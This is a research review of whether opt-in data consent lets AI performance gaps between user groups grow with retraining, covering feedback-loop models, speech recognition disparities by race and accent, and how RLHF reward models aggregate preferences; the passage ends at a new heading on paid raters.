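AI companies could find out more directly which chatbot users agree to share data and which decline. Where accounts have a setting that controls whether a user's data is used to train models, the company can count how many people switch it off in each country or language. Surveys are a weaker substitute, because people don't always do what they say they would.

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Although 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed their finances. On average, respondents were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their search history, email or device in return for better answers, or even for a premium subscription worth $200 a month.

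These answers are about sharing additional data, which is a bigger request than letting a company train on existing chats. There may also be a willing minority that the averages don't show, and under an opt-in rule that minority would supply all the data.

Tran and colleagues also had each participant judge 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied in who received the conversations, where the recipient was based, what it wanted them for and how it protected them. People found the sharing more acceptable when the scenario included informed consent, anonymised conversations or the removal of identifying details. The purpose made no detectable difference, though it ranged from training future AI models to advertising and fighting terrorism. Users who object to sharing may therefore mind a company taking their conversations without asking more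 than they mind its using them for AI training.

### Does bad service itself lower consent?

Poor service, low income, old age and distrust often go together, so a low consent rate among under-served users wouldn't show that poor service caused it. None of these studies measured how many errors an AI system made for each person and then recorded whether that person shared data, though a few came closer than the rest.

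In a Dutch study in the health review, pharmacists wrote to people taking lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, to ask whether researchers could read their records. Patients who had used two or more epilepsy drugs were about a third more likely to decline than those who had used one. Some had presumably switched because an earlier drug failed, so medicine had served them badly. But patients with more long-term illness and patients on antidepressants also declined more often, so the cause may have been ill health in general.

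In a second Dutch study, of young people in secure residential care, those who agreed to share their data stayed in treatment for an average of 215 days, and those who refused stayed for 140. The institutions asked for consent at intake, before the young people had experienced the treatment, so the difference doesn't show that people who get more out of a service are more willing to share. More likely, something about the young people or their circumstances affected both their answer and the length of their stay.

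The Michigan survey offers the most relevant evidence because its measure of trust included students' confidence that the university could help them reach their learning and career goals. That is close to asking how well the university serves them. Li and colleagues found that trust was one of three factors that predicted whether a student agreed to share data, along with concern about the amount of data collected and comfort with instructors using it. Black students reported less trust. These results fit the idea that people who feel badly served are less likely to share data, but only 119 students completed the survey and 25 of them had refused, so the estimate is uncertain. Students may also distrust a university for reasons unrelated to how well it has taught them.

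There is also slight evidence of the opposite effect, in which people share data because they hope it will help fix a problem. Christopher Brooks, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan School of Information that several students had agreed because they hoped their data would help others, though he did not say that the university had served those students badly.

A developer could separate these explanations by giving an improved speech recogniser to a random half of the users with a particular accent, waiting a few weeks, and then asking both halves to share recordings. The two halves would have similar average age, income and prior distrust, so a higher consent rate among those with the better recogniser would show that better service had raised it.

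## Does the gap grow with each retraining?

In theory, the gap grows with each retraining if bad service does enough to discourage people from taking part and the model has to compromise between groups. Under weaker conditions, it widens for a few rounds and then stops, or it closes. These findings come almost entirely from equations and simulated users, and the closest field studies don't test the full feedback loop.

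### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, built a model that much later work takes up. They had in mind a speech recogniser that drives away people with minority accents. Time passes in rounds. In each round people use the current model, some of them quit, newcomers arrive, and the developer refits the model to everyone who is there. The number of users in group k, written λₖ, changes like this:

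λₖ(next round) = λₖ(now) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here Rₖ is the group's average loss under the current model, ν(Rₖ) is the fraction of the group that stays, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The fraction that stays falls as the loss rises. In the simplest version, ν(Rₖ) = 1 − Rₖ, so if the model gets 10% of a group's cases wrong, the group loses 10% of its users before the next round.

Newcomers keep any group from disappearing. If 1,000 people join each group every round, a group for which the model is wrong half the time settles at 2,000 users, because at that size 1,000 also leave each round. A group with a 1% error rate settles at 100,000, so the first group ends up as 2% of the data even though both gain newcomers at the same rate. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) simulates a harsher case, in which newcomers are assumed to follow existing users, so a group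 that loses users also recruits more slowly.

A gap can develop even between groups that start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups with 1,000 users each and 1,000 newcomers a round. The model sorts points into two classes with a straight line. One line works well for both groups, but the line that is ideal for either group alone is right only half the time for the other. Training begins with the shared line. Then, by chance, the model does slightly worse on one group, a few more of that group's members leave, and the next line shifts toward the other group's ideal line. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the group that the model had initially served slightly worse. In repeated runs, the model's accuracy on that group usually collapsed sometime after round 300.

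Whether this happens depends on what Hashimoto and colleagues call a fixed point, which is a mix of users that reproduces itself from one round to the next. A fixed point is fair if every group gets the same loss. It is stable if a small disturbance shrinks over the following rounds, and unstable if the disturbance grows. For K groups of equal size with equal losses, they proved that the fair point is unstable whenever

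sensitivity of the losses to the mix > K × (1 − ν) / (−ν′)

The left side measures how much the groups' losses change after a small shift in the mix of users. The right side depends on ν′, the rate at which the fraction of users who stay changes with loss, so it is large when users hardly react to bad service.

In a simple example with two groups, everyone in one group has the value −1 and everyone in the other has +1. The model outputs a single number for everybody, and a user's loss is the squared distance between that number and their own value. The fair output is 0. If the fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss), the fair point is unstable, but only by a small margin. A slight imbalance grows by about 10% with each retraining and takes seven retrainings to double. If the loss is plain distance, the fair point is unstable no matter how users react, because even the slightest majority moves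 the output all the way to its own value.

Hashimoto and colleagues also trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, with different mixes of African-American English and Standard American English. Then 1,000 crowd workers each used one of the systems to copy ten tweets in one of the two dialects, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to estimate how retention depends on the training mix, and simulated the later rounds because a live experiment would have cost too much. With ordinary training, retention for African-American English was about 70%, and training for the worst case instead of the average raised it to 85%. The workers typed whichever dialect they were given, which may not have been their own, and some who said they would keep using a system might not have done so.

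### When people stay but stop sharing

In that model, people the product serves badly stop using it and so also drop out of the data. Under an opt-in rule, they can stop sharing data but keep using the product despite its errors. The number of users then stays the same, and the consent rate takes the place of the retention rate in the model.

The example with −1 and +1 is easy to adapt. Take two groups of equal size and a model that outputs one number, m. Suppose each person consents with probability e^(−k × loss), where k measures how strongly bad service puts people off sharing. The developer trains the next model on the people who consent, so the next m is their average value:

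next m = (e^(−k(m − 1)²) − e^(−k(m + 1)²)) / (e^(−k(m − 1)²) + e^(−k(m + 1)²)) = tanh(2km)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. Near zero it is almost a straight line with a slope of 1, so each retraining multiplies a small m by about 2k.

With k = 1, a model that starts at 0.05, very slightly favouring the +1 group, moves to 0.10, 0.20, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.85 over the next five rounds and settles near 0.96.

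| | Fair model (m = 0) | After it settles (m ≈ 0.96) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss for the +1 group | 1 | 0.002 |
| Loss for the −1 group | 1 | 3.8 |
| Consent rate of the +1 group | 37% | 99.8% |
| Consent rate of the −1 group | 37% | 2% |
| Average loss among people who share | 1 | 0.08 |
| Average loss among all users | 1 | 1.9 |

The average loss over all users has nearly doubled, but the result looks like a success to the developer because the overall consent rate has risen from 37% to 51% and the loss among people who share has fallen by more than 90%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about non-native speakers who give up on voice products. It calls this a sampling feedback loop, which may be hard to detect because the recogniser then receives only native speech.

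With k = 0.25, each retraining halves the imbalance, so the gap shrinks toward zero. The threshold for growth is k = 0.5, where an extra unit of loss cuts a group's consent rate by 39%. Whether real users react this strongly is unknown.

People may also rarely revisit a consent setting. If only a tenth of users reconsidered theirs between retrainings, a small imbalance at k = 1 would grow by about 10% a round instead of doubling. That would give the developer more time, but the threshold would still be 0.5 and the process would end up in the same place.

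Real groups usually differ in size, and when they do, the gap can widen even below the threshold. Suppose the +1 group makes up 80% of users. A model trained on everybody outputs 0.6, because the average is closer to the majority's value, and the difference between the two groups' losses is 2.4. If the developer switches to opt-in data and k is 0.25, the difference rises to 3.03 after the first retraining and 3.16 after the second, and eventually settles at 3.19. About 80% of the widening comes from the first retraining. A developer that saw the gap level off after two releases might conclude that there was no feedback, even though feedback had made the gap about a third wider than it was when the model was trained on everybody.

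The closest published model to this one is in Raab, Boczar and colleagues (2024), *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies*. Their population also has a fixed size, and each group's participation rate falls as its loss rises. They show that a firm which keeps improving its model for its current participants, without allowing for how others will react, can worsen both its overall results and the disparity, even when it starts close to a good and fair solution. In their illustration, where loss runs from −1 (best) to 0 (worst), participation drops steeply, from 88% to 12%, as loss rises from −0.72 to −0.52. They also assume that each group's participants are typical of the group, which rules out the possibility that people with the strongest accents decline most often. They suggest that a firm could learn how people react by giving slightly different models to random sets of users.

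### What would break the loop

The consent example assumes that everyone in a group is identical, that the developer has unlimited data and that it trains only on the latest volunteers. Its most important assumption is that the model must output the same number for both groups. If it could output −1 for one group and +1 for the other, both would have zero loss, and consent rates wouldn't matter as long as some members of each group consented.

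In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves a general version of this for a developer who repeatedly retrains a model whose predictions affect the next round of data. Each release can arbitrarily change how often different kinds of input appear, provided that none disappears. If the model is flexible enough to treat every input separately, these changes don't affect the best prediction for any given input. By this argument, a recogniser that can identify an accent from the audio needn't lose accuracy on one accent to gain it on another.

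But Hardt's theorem assumes unlimited data, and a group that rarely consents can still suffer from having too few examples. This shortage also reinforces itself, though more gently. In the example with groups A and B, a group's error is proportional to its number of examples to the power −0.3. Under that power law, if a 1% rise in error cuts the group's consent rate by 1%, the missing examples raise its error by another 0.3%, which lowers consent again. These increases shrink quickly, and the total rise in error levels off at about 1.4%. They would grow instead only if a 1% rise in error cut consent by more than about 3.3%.

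Data from other sources also weakens the loop. Suppose 20% of each training set consists of recordings the developer buys, split evenly between the two equal groups. With k = 1, the model settles at about 0.71 instead of 0.96, and the worse-served group's loss is 2.9 instead of 3.8. The gap closes completely only when the bought recordings make up at least half of the training set.

Hardt finds that language models trained partly on their own output need much less outside data. If 10% of each round's data is fresh and 90% comes from the previous model, the remaining error shrinks by a tenth each round, so about 35% of the original error is left after ten rounds. Any constant share of fresh data eventually works, because the model can learn the right answer separately for each context. This assumes that the fresh data is correct. If it comes from volunteers who speak or write differently from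 the people who decline, retraining will make the model settle on the volunteers' usage.

The loop can reverse if dissatisfied users share more data to complain, which makes k negative in the consent example. With one group at 80% of users and k at −0.25, the output settles near 0.44, which serves the smaller group better than the 0.6 from training on everybody. If the urge to complain were very strong, the model would overcorrect and swing back and forth between the groups.

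Competition between companies can also help. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models several services, with users moving toward whichever works best for them and each service retraining on the users it has. The paper proves that in any outcome that is stable under small disturbances, each group uses a single service. In the example with −1 and +1, two competing developers could end up serving one group each, with no loss for either group. With only one service available, the same kind of retraining can leave one group with a high loss.

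This offers limited reassurance about opt-in data collection, because someone who stops sharing data but keeps using the product gives no data to a rival, and a small group may have no rival service to go to. Adding a "null learner", a service that never changes, lets Dean and colleagues' framework include people who opt out altogether.

### Rules that don't keep people in

In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) tested whether a developer can stop the loop by requiring the model to treat groups equally. They used almost the same update equation as Hashimoto and colleagues. In their setting, a model decides yes or no about people from two groups by comparing each person's score with a cut-off, and the developer chooses the cut-offs again each round.

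They first proved that, under a condition they call monotonicity, an imbalance continues once it begins. The condition holds when an increase in one group's share of users makes the next model better for that group and worse for the other, so that more of the first group stay and fewer of the second. If the system starts out nearly empty and one group's share begins to fall, that share falls in every later round. How far it falls depends on the final retention rates. If both groups gain equal numbers of newcomers and 90% of one group and 80% of the other stay each round, the first ends up twice as large as the second.

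They then imposed four fairness rules and assumed that people leave because of errors:

- The same cut-off for both groups.
- The same rate of "yes" decisions in both groups (statistical parity).
- The same rate of wrongly given "yes" decisions (a form of equal opportunity).
- The same average loss.

Only equal loss kept the groups' sizes in proportion to their numbers of newcomers. The monotonicity condition still holds under the other three rules, and in simulations one group came to dominate, sometimes when the other attracted more newcomers. Small changes in the number of newcomers could lead to very different final mixes.

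A rule retains people only if it equalises whatever makes them leave. Loan applicants may leave because the lender rejects them, while users of a speech recogniser are more likely to leave because of its mistakes. Using the same cut-off for every accent to decide whether someone has said the wake word wouldn't equalise those mistakes, though it would look even-handed. Equalising loss has a drawback too, because a developer can do it by making the model worse for the group it serves well. The developer also has to know each group's loss, including that of people who share no data.

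Retraining can settle into a stable state that is unfair. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example in which 70% of users have the value 1 and 30% have the value 0. The model outputs the same number for everyone, and each round the group with the higher loss gives up some of its share to the other. No newcomers replace the people who leave, so the smaller group is gone within about six rounds. After that, retraining no longer changes the model, and the system is stable. Jin and colleagues also show that common remedies, such as penalizing unequal losses at each round, can keep the process from settling at all.

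A classifier can also influence who takes part. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes a firm that uses a classifier to decide which job candidates get a trial period, which is costly for the candidate. For each group, the firm publishes the classifier's precision, meaning the share of people it passes who turn out to be qualified. Candidates apply only if their group's precision is at least as high as the cost of the trial divided by the job's value to them.

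If the trial costs half of what the job is worth, a group in which 50% of people are qualified will apply as long as the classifier is at least 50% accurate for it. A group in which 30% are qualified will apply only if the accuracy is at least 70%. The group with fewer qualified members therefore needs a more accurate classifier before its members will apply. Horowitz and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the firm can control which groups apply. Since the firm measures its classifier's accuracy only on people who apply, it can raise that figure by discouraging the groups it finds hard to assess. A developer that tests its model only on volunteers has the same incentive, whether or not it intends to act on it. But its users usually have no published accuracy figure for their group and can judge the model only by their own experience.

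### What is real and what is simulated

These studies differ in which parts of the loop they assume, but all of them assume or simulate how people react from one round to the next.

| Work | Data from real people | Assumed or simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | 1,000 survey answers about autocomplete | How user numbers change over time |
| Zhang and colleagues | Records of adults' incomes | Who leaves and who arrives |
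| Raab and colleagues | US census data and film preferences | How participation responds to loss |
| Horowitz and colleagues | Data for training the classifier | Who applies |
| Dean and colleagues | Data for setting the starting point | How users move between services |
| *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* | Two datasets common in fairness research | When wrong predictions make users quit |

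The simulations show that the loop is possible and which quantities control it. They can't show how often it happens, because the researchers chose the reaction that drives it.

The closest field evidence comes from speech recognition. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. In each dataset they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or standard southern British, with the minority accent that had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English.

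The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of those, which includes the Irish recordings, the gap grew again with each of the last few releases, and the newest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period. In the worst case, a minority accent's error rate rose by 65 points between generations of systems, while results for mainstream American English stayed reliably good. With only 16 systems, a correlation has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be significant, so a modest narrowing in the other six datasets could have gone undetected.

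These results are evidence against the idea that such gaps disappear as models improve, but they provide little evidence about whether missing consent keeps them open. The 16 systems come from several organisations, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Carnegie Mellon University, so the results don't track one product as it is retrained on its own users' data. Metzger and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how developers test their systems. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports considered accent diversity at all. A developer that tests every release only on mainstream American English will notice a decline there but can miss a much larger one for everyone else.

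A direct test would track each group's error rate and consent rate before and after every retraining, across several releases of one product. If this feedback loop exists, a group whose errors rise after one release should share less data before the next, and its errors should then rise more than those of a similar group whose consent rate held steady.

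## What has speech recognition shown?

Speech recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than others, and Amazon has reported that under 1% of its training data came from a group it served especially badly. But none of the studies below tracked who had agreed to share their recordings, so they can't show that missing consent caused the shortage of data or the errors. When researchers asked badly recognised speakers whether they would contribute their voices, most said yes.

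### How to count errors

Word error rate (WER), introduced in the previous section, is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "remind me to call my mother at nine" and the recogniser outputs "remind me call my brother at nine thirty". The output omits "to", replaces "mother" with "brother" and adds "thirty". Three errors in eight spoken words give a WER of 37.5%.

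Every error counts equally, even though dropping "to" does no harm here and the other two errors would lead the user to call the wrong person half an hour late. The error rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words that weren't spoken. It is also calculated against a human transcript, so if the transcriber mishears the speaker, a correct machine transcript counts as wrong.

### Five commercial systems in 2020

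The best-known measurement of a gap between groups comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The researchers tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers lived in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black town in North Carolina. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and Humboldt County, both in California. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched 2,141 snippets from Black speakers with as many from white speakers, so that age, gender and snippet length were similar in both sets.

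The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest error rate, at 41%. Transcripts bad enough to be useless, with a WER above 50%, made up 23% of the snippets from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

The systems knew at least 98% of the words that either group used, so vocabulary didn't explain the gap. Koenecke and colleagues then found 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The five systems' average WER on these phrases was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The gap therefore seemed to come from how the systems handled pronunciation and rhythm. The researchers thought the likely cause was too little training audio from Black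 speakers, but they tested the systems from outside and had no figures on the companies' training audio.

Race was also a rough guide to who was badly served. A linguist counted features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation, in 150 of the snippets. These features were most common in Princeville, where the median WER was 38%, and less common in Washington, where it was 31%. They were rare in Rochester, where the median was 20%, close to the 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites. Collecting more recordings from Black customers in Rochester might do little to improve recognition for those in Princeville.

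### Speakers or recordings?

The Princeville interviews also differ from the others in that they were recorded on cassette tape, in 2004. To find out how much of the error came from the tape, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, ran OpenAI's Whisper on the interviews and got a WER of 56%. They then ran it on 316 utterances from a documentary film in which Princeville residents talk to an interviewer in much the same way, but are recorded with professional equipment. WER on the film was 29%, not far above the 25% to 27% for digital recordings of Black speakers in two cities in Georgia.

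This is a serious objection to the Princeville figure. Comparing identical phrases doesn't resolve it, because those phrases came from the same recordings. But Li, Cohen and Pakhomov call their evidence preliminary, and people may speak more carefully to a film crew than to a researcher with a tape recorder. The objection also doesn't apply to Washington, where Koenecke and colleagues used digital recordings from 2016. The median WER there was still nearly twice that of the white speakers, so tape probably explains only part of the overall gap.

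Another weakness of the 2020 comparison was that all the white speakers came from California and all the Black speakers from the East. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided both problems by using speakers from one region, the Pacific Northwest, recorded under the same conditions. Sixteen people, four from each of four ethnic groups, read out words in the sentence "write ___ today". The researchers ran the recordings through four commercial systems in 2022.

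| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama (Native American) | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| ChicanX (Mexican American) | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The average gap between Black and white speakers is 5 points here, compared with 16 in the 2020 study. The systems may have improved less than this difference suggests, because dialect features are more frequent in conversation than in word lists. With four speakers in each group, one person who is hard to understand could also change a group's figure considerably.

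Scott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to vowels, for example when a speaker pronounces "caught" and "cot" differently but the system treats them as sounding alike. Their counts only weakly support this. Of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made on the African American speakers, only 13 coincided with any of the three pronunciation features the paper tabulates.

### Gaps in newer systems

The most recent systems still have large gaps, at least for people who speak English as a second language. As the previous section described, Metzger and colleagues found that the gap had narrowed significantly in only two of eight datasets. In one of those two, even the system that was most accurate on Vietnamese-accented English had a WER 10 points higher than it did on mainstream American English.

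They also averaged the increase in WER across every case in which a later system did worse than an earlier one. The average increase was larger for the minority accent in all eight datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in six. In one dataset, it was 14.1 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, and 2.7 points for mainstream Americans. Some of this difference may arise because a group with a WER near zero has less room for swings between systems. But a swing can still be drastic for the speaker. On unscripted Korean-accented English, Meta's Omnilingual, released in November 2025, had a WER 15 points higher than a system NVIDIA had released four months earlier.

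There is less recent evidence on African American English. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, attribute the gap partly to training data that favours mainstream American English. In their own experiment, they studied speakers who drop the last consonant of words such as "hand". They found that two speech models, including a small version of Whisper, kept traces of the missing consonant in their internal representations, so the models still had some of the information needed to recover the word.

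### Amazon's worst-served ZIP codes

Outside researchers can measure errors, but they can rarely see how much training data each group supplied. Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues worked at Amazon and could see both for users of its voice assistant (*Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, 2022).

The researchers had no demographic information about individual users, so they estimated each device's ZIP code (US postal code) from its location and looked up the area in census data. For each census category, they compared the ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to it with the rest of the country. They kept the category with the largest gap, which the paper does not name. It covered 431 of 41,696 ZIP codes. On a smaller set of transcribed recordings, the word error rate in those ZIP codes was 42% higher than elsewhere, so a rate of 10% elsewhere would mean about 14% there. People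 in both groups of ZIP codes made similar kinds of requests, so differences in what they asked for don't explain the gap.

Neighbours don't all talk alike, so the researchers also grouped speakers by voice. A neural network turned each person's recordings of the wake word into a list of numbers describing how they sound, and an algorithm sorted the speakers into 50 clusters. The researchers then ranked the clusters by the recogniser's confidence in its own transcripts and took the lowest tenth. A developer that discards low-confidence clips before training would lose these speakers' clips first. Their WER was 65% higher than everyone else's. A large gap was likely because the clusters were chosen for low confidence, and the study didn't establish what these speakers had in common. But the researchers didn't need census data for this method, and they found a badly served group that made up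 10% of the population instead of 0.8%.

Human transcribers also had more trouble with the same people. When three transcribers worked independently on a clip, all three disagreed on 26% of clips from the worst-served ZIP codes and 17% of clips from elsewhere. The voice clusters showed a similar pattern. Recordings that under-served users do share may therefore get less reliable labels and contribute less to the next model than their number suggests.

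The worst-served ZIP codes supplied 0.8% of the training data, which Dheram and colleagues describe as under-representation. But people in those ZIP codes also accounted for only about 1% of the time customers spent talking to the assistant (48,000 of 4.5 million hours), so their share of the data roughly matched their share of use. The 0.8% figure shows that the group was small, and gives no sign that its members withheld recordings more often than others. It also shows that a roughly proportional sample can leave a large gap, as one would expect if small groups need more than their share of the data.

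### What the remedies achieved

Dheram and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap between ZIP codes in a fairly small recogniser, where it started at 56%. They first oversampled the worst-served areas, adding recordings from them until these made up 9% of the training data. A stronger recogniser transcribed the extra recordings, so people didn't have to label them. They also tried giving the model an extra input that marked whether each recording came from one of the worst-served ZIP codes.

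| Training method | Share of data from worst-served ZIP codes | Errors in those ZIP codes | Errors elsewhere | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.8% | – | – | 56.3% |
| Oversampling | 9% | 5% fewer | 1.6% more | 46.2% |
| Group marker | 0.8% | 10% fewer | 1.6% more | 38.5% |
| Both | 9% | 9% fewer | 1.6% more | 40.0% |

Raising the group's share elevenfold cut its errors by only 5%. Under the power law in the earlier example with groups A and B, eleven times as much data would have roughly halved them. That example assumed accurate labels and no benefit from other people's data, and neither assumption holds here. Many of the added clips may also have come from outside the worst-served group, since a classifier that judged recordings by sound put only 40% of the clips from these ZIP codes in that group. Even so, a shortage of recordings probably explains only part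 of this gap.

The marker produced twice the improvement without any new data. This fits the idea that the recogniser's training had produced a compromise between different ways of speaking, and that it improved once it could distinguish them. Combining the remedies brought no further gain, which the researchers attributed to the poor match between ZIP codes and speech. They didn't try either remedy on the voice clusters.

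Extra data can also fail to improve recognition of recordings from other sources. When Li, Cohen and Pakhomov fine-tuned Whisper on the interviews with Black speakers, its average WER fell from 34% to 27% on other clips from those interviews but rose from 29% to 82% on the Princeville film.

### What people do when a recogniser fails

Speech recognition errors can reduce the data a developer collects before anyone sees a consent screen, because people change how they use a product that gets their words wrong. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed and interviewed 215 people in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson between 2023 and 2025. Participants included Black, Creole, Caribbean Hispanic and Native American speakers. All of them used voice technology regularly and described themselves as speakers of an under-represented dialect.

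Participants could choose several responses to a failure. The study did not measure the data people supplied, so the last column of the table is an inference from what each response involves.

| Response | Share of participants | Likely effect on the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating the request | 83% | More recordings |
| Speaking louder | 73% | As many recordings, but less natural speech |
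| Slowing down | 71% | As many recordings, but less natural speech |
| Doing the task by hand | 69% | Fewer recordings |
| Changing the wording | 60% | As many recordings, but less typical wording |
| "I just stop using it" | 50% | Fewer recordings, or none |
| Imitating the assistant | 27% | As many recordings, but less of the speaker's own accent |
| Asking someone else to do it | 22% | Recordings of another person's voice |

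(The figures for speaking louder, slowing down, changing the wording and doing the task by hand exclude Atlanta, where the questionnaire offered a single option for changing one's speech. There, 58% chose it.)

Changing one's speech may be the hardest of these effects for a developer to notice. One participant on the Gulf Coast told the researchers, "I put on my white voice when I use it." This person might appear in the data as a satisfied user from an under-served group who contributed plenty of recordings, but almost none in the dialect the recogniser needs to learn. Earlier work suggests the habit is common. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) had 30 African American users keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology, and 28 said they had changed how they spoke to it. The researchers had picked people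 who already believed their way of speaking caused errors, so the sample was not typical. Google's researchers raise the same concern about changed speech in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023).

When people repeat themselves, it may help the developer, because the first attempt is often in their ordinary voice and the second is a sign that the first failed. That advantage disappears once people learn to adjust their speech from the start, as one participant in Atlanta reported doing.

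It is unclear how many people give up for good. Liang and Wassink treat "I just stop using it" as abandoning the technology, but all their participants still used voice technology regularly, so some probably meant they gave up on one task or one device. The survey would also have missed most people who had quit altogether. The share who gave this answer ranged from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson, where most participants were Native American. Some people have little choice but to keep using speech recognition. Mei, Choi and colleagues, in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, point out that people with speech disorders such as aphasia depend on it more than others do.

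### Would badly served speakers share their recordings?

People who quit a product or do tasks by hand contribute less data under any consent rule. The hypothesis about opt-in data also requires that people who keep using the product share less because it serves them badly. The little evidence available points the other way. Liang and Wassink asked participants whether they would provide voice samples or feedback to help improve recognition of different dialects and accents. About 75% said yes, 18% said maybe and 7% said no. Some participants in the diary study by Mengesha and colleagues also offered to share voice samples.

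Willingness to contribute data was lowest in Atlanta, where 62% said they would contribute and 48% said they had stopped using speech recognition. Most people there who did not agree to contribute said they might, but would need more information. In Tucson, more people said they had stopped using the technology (80%), but more were also willing to contribute (76%). The researchers recruited people differently in each place, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

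A developer shouldn't expect three-quarters of such users to opt in on a consent screen, because the people surveyed were answering university researchers who described a purpose that would directly benefit them, while a company's setting usually promises a general improvement. One Atlanta participant was willing to contribute but expected payment. The survey also had no comparison group of well-served speakers, who might have been more or less willing.

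Refusals to opt in can't have caused the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found, though they may have helped to sustain it since. The researchers submitted their paper in October 2019, about five weeks after Apple announced that it would make voice review opt-in and a year before Microsoft stopped storing voice clips. The systems they tested had been trained mainly on data collected under the older rules.

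The later results by Scott and colleagues are weak evidence that opt-in collection widens the gaps between groups. In 2022, Apple and Google, which had both switched to opt-in review, each had a gap of 10 points between Black and white speakers, while Amazon, which still collected recordings by default, had a gap of 2 points. But each figure comes from four people per group. IBM had no gap between Black and white speakers, yet it had the largest gap between ChicanX and white speakers. The Amazon and Google products tested were also transcription services for businesses, which may not learn from the same recordings as the companies' voice assistants.

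## Whose preferences shape a chatbot trained on human feedback?

A chatbot trained on human feedback mostly reflects the tastes of whoever supplied the most judgments, though the developer's instructions and the answers people had to choose from limit their influence. Some of these people are paid raters, whom developers recruit and screen. Others are the very few ordinary users who press a button under an answer to rate it. None of the studies below compares how often well-served and under-served users rate answers, so they can't show whether volunteered ratings favour the well-served.

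### From pairs of answers to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on a reward model, which learns from people's judgments to score answers. Developers commonly train it on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each answer has a score, r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

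If responses A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person will choose A. The chance is 73% if A's score is 1 point higher and 90% if it is 2.2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

Suppose 100 people compare a brisk answer with a warm one, and 90 prefer the brisk one. The scores that best fit these choices put the brisk answer ahead by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, regardless of who is asking. If the developer trains the chatbot only to score highly, it will give the brisk answer every time, including to the 10 people who prefer the warm one.

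Developers often soften this by penalising the chatbot for straying from the original model. If that model gave brisk and warm answers equally often, the trained chatbot is brisk 90% of the time at one penalty setting and 99% of the time at half that penalty. But the 10 who prefer warm answers still get them no more often than anyone else.

A 90 to 10 mix can come from a much more evenly divided population. If 60% of users prefer brisk answers and 30% of them consent, while only 5% of the others do, 90% of the data will come from users who prefer brisk answers. A chatbot that only maximises the score would be brisk either way, because 60% is already a majority. With the stronger penalty, the opt-in data would raise the share of brisk answers from 60% to 90%. In the worst case, consent reverses the majority. If only 40% of users like brisk answers but they consent three times as often as the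 rest, they supply two-thirds of the judgments, and the score-maximising chatbot would be brisk even though most users don't prefer that.

The formula also gives every judgment equal weight, so someone who makes 1,000 comparisons has as much influence as 100 people who make ten each. It records which answer the rater preferred, but not how strongly. Less compromise is needed when the conversation reveals what the user wants. For example, a reward model can learn to score warm answers higher after a message about a bereavement, much as a speech recogniser can treat an accent separately once it can identify it.

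### Who the paid raters are

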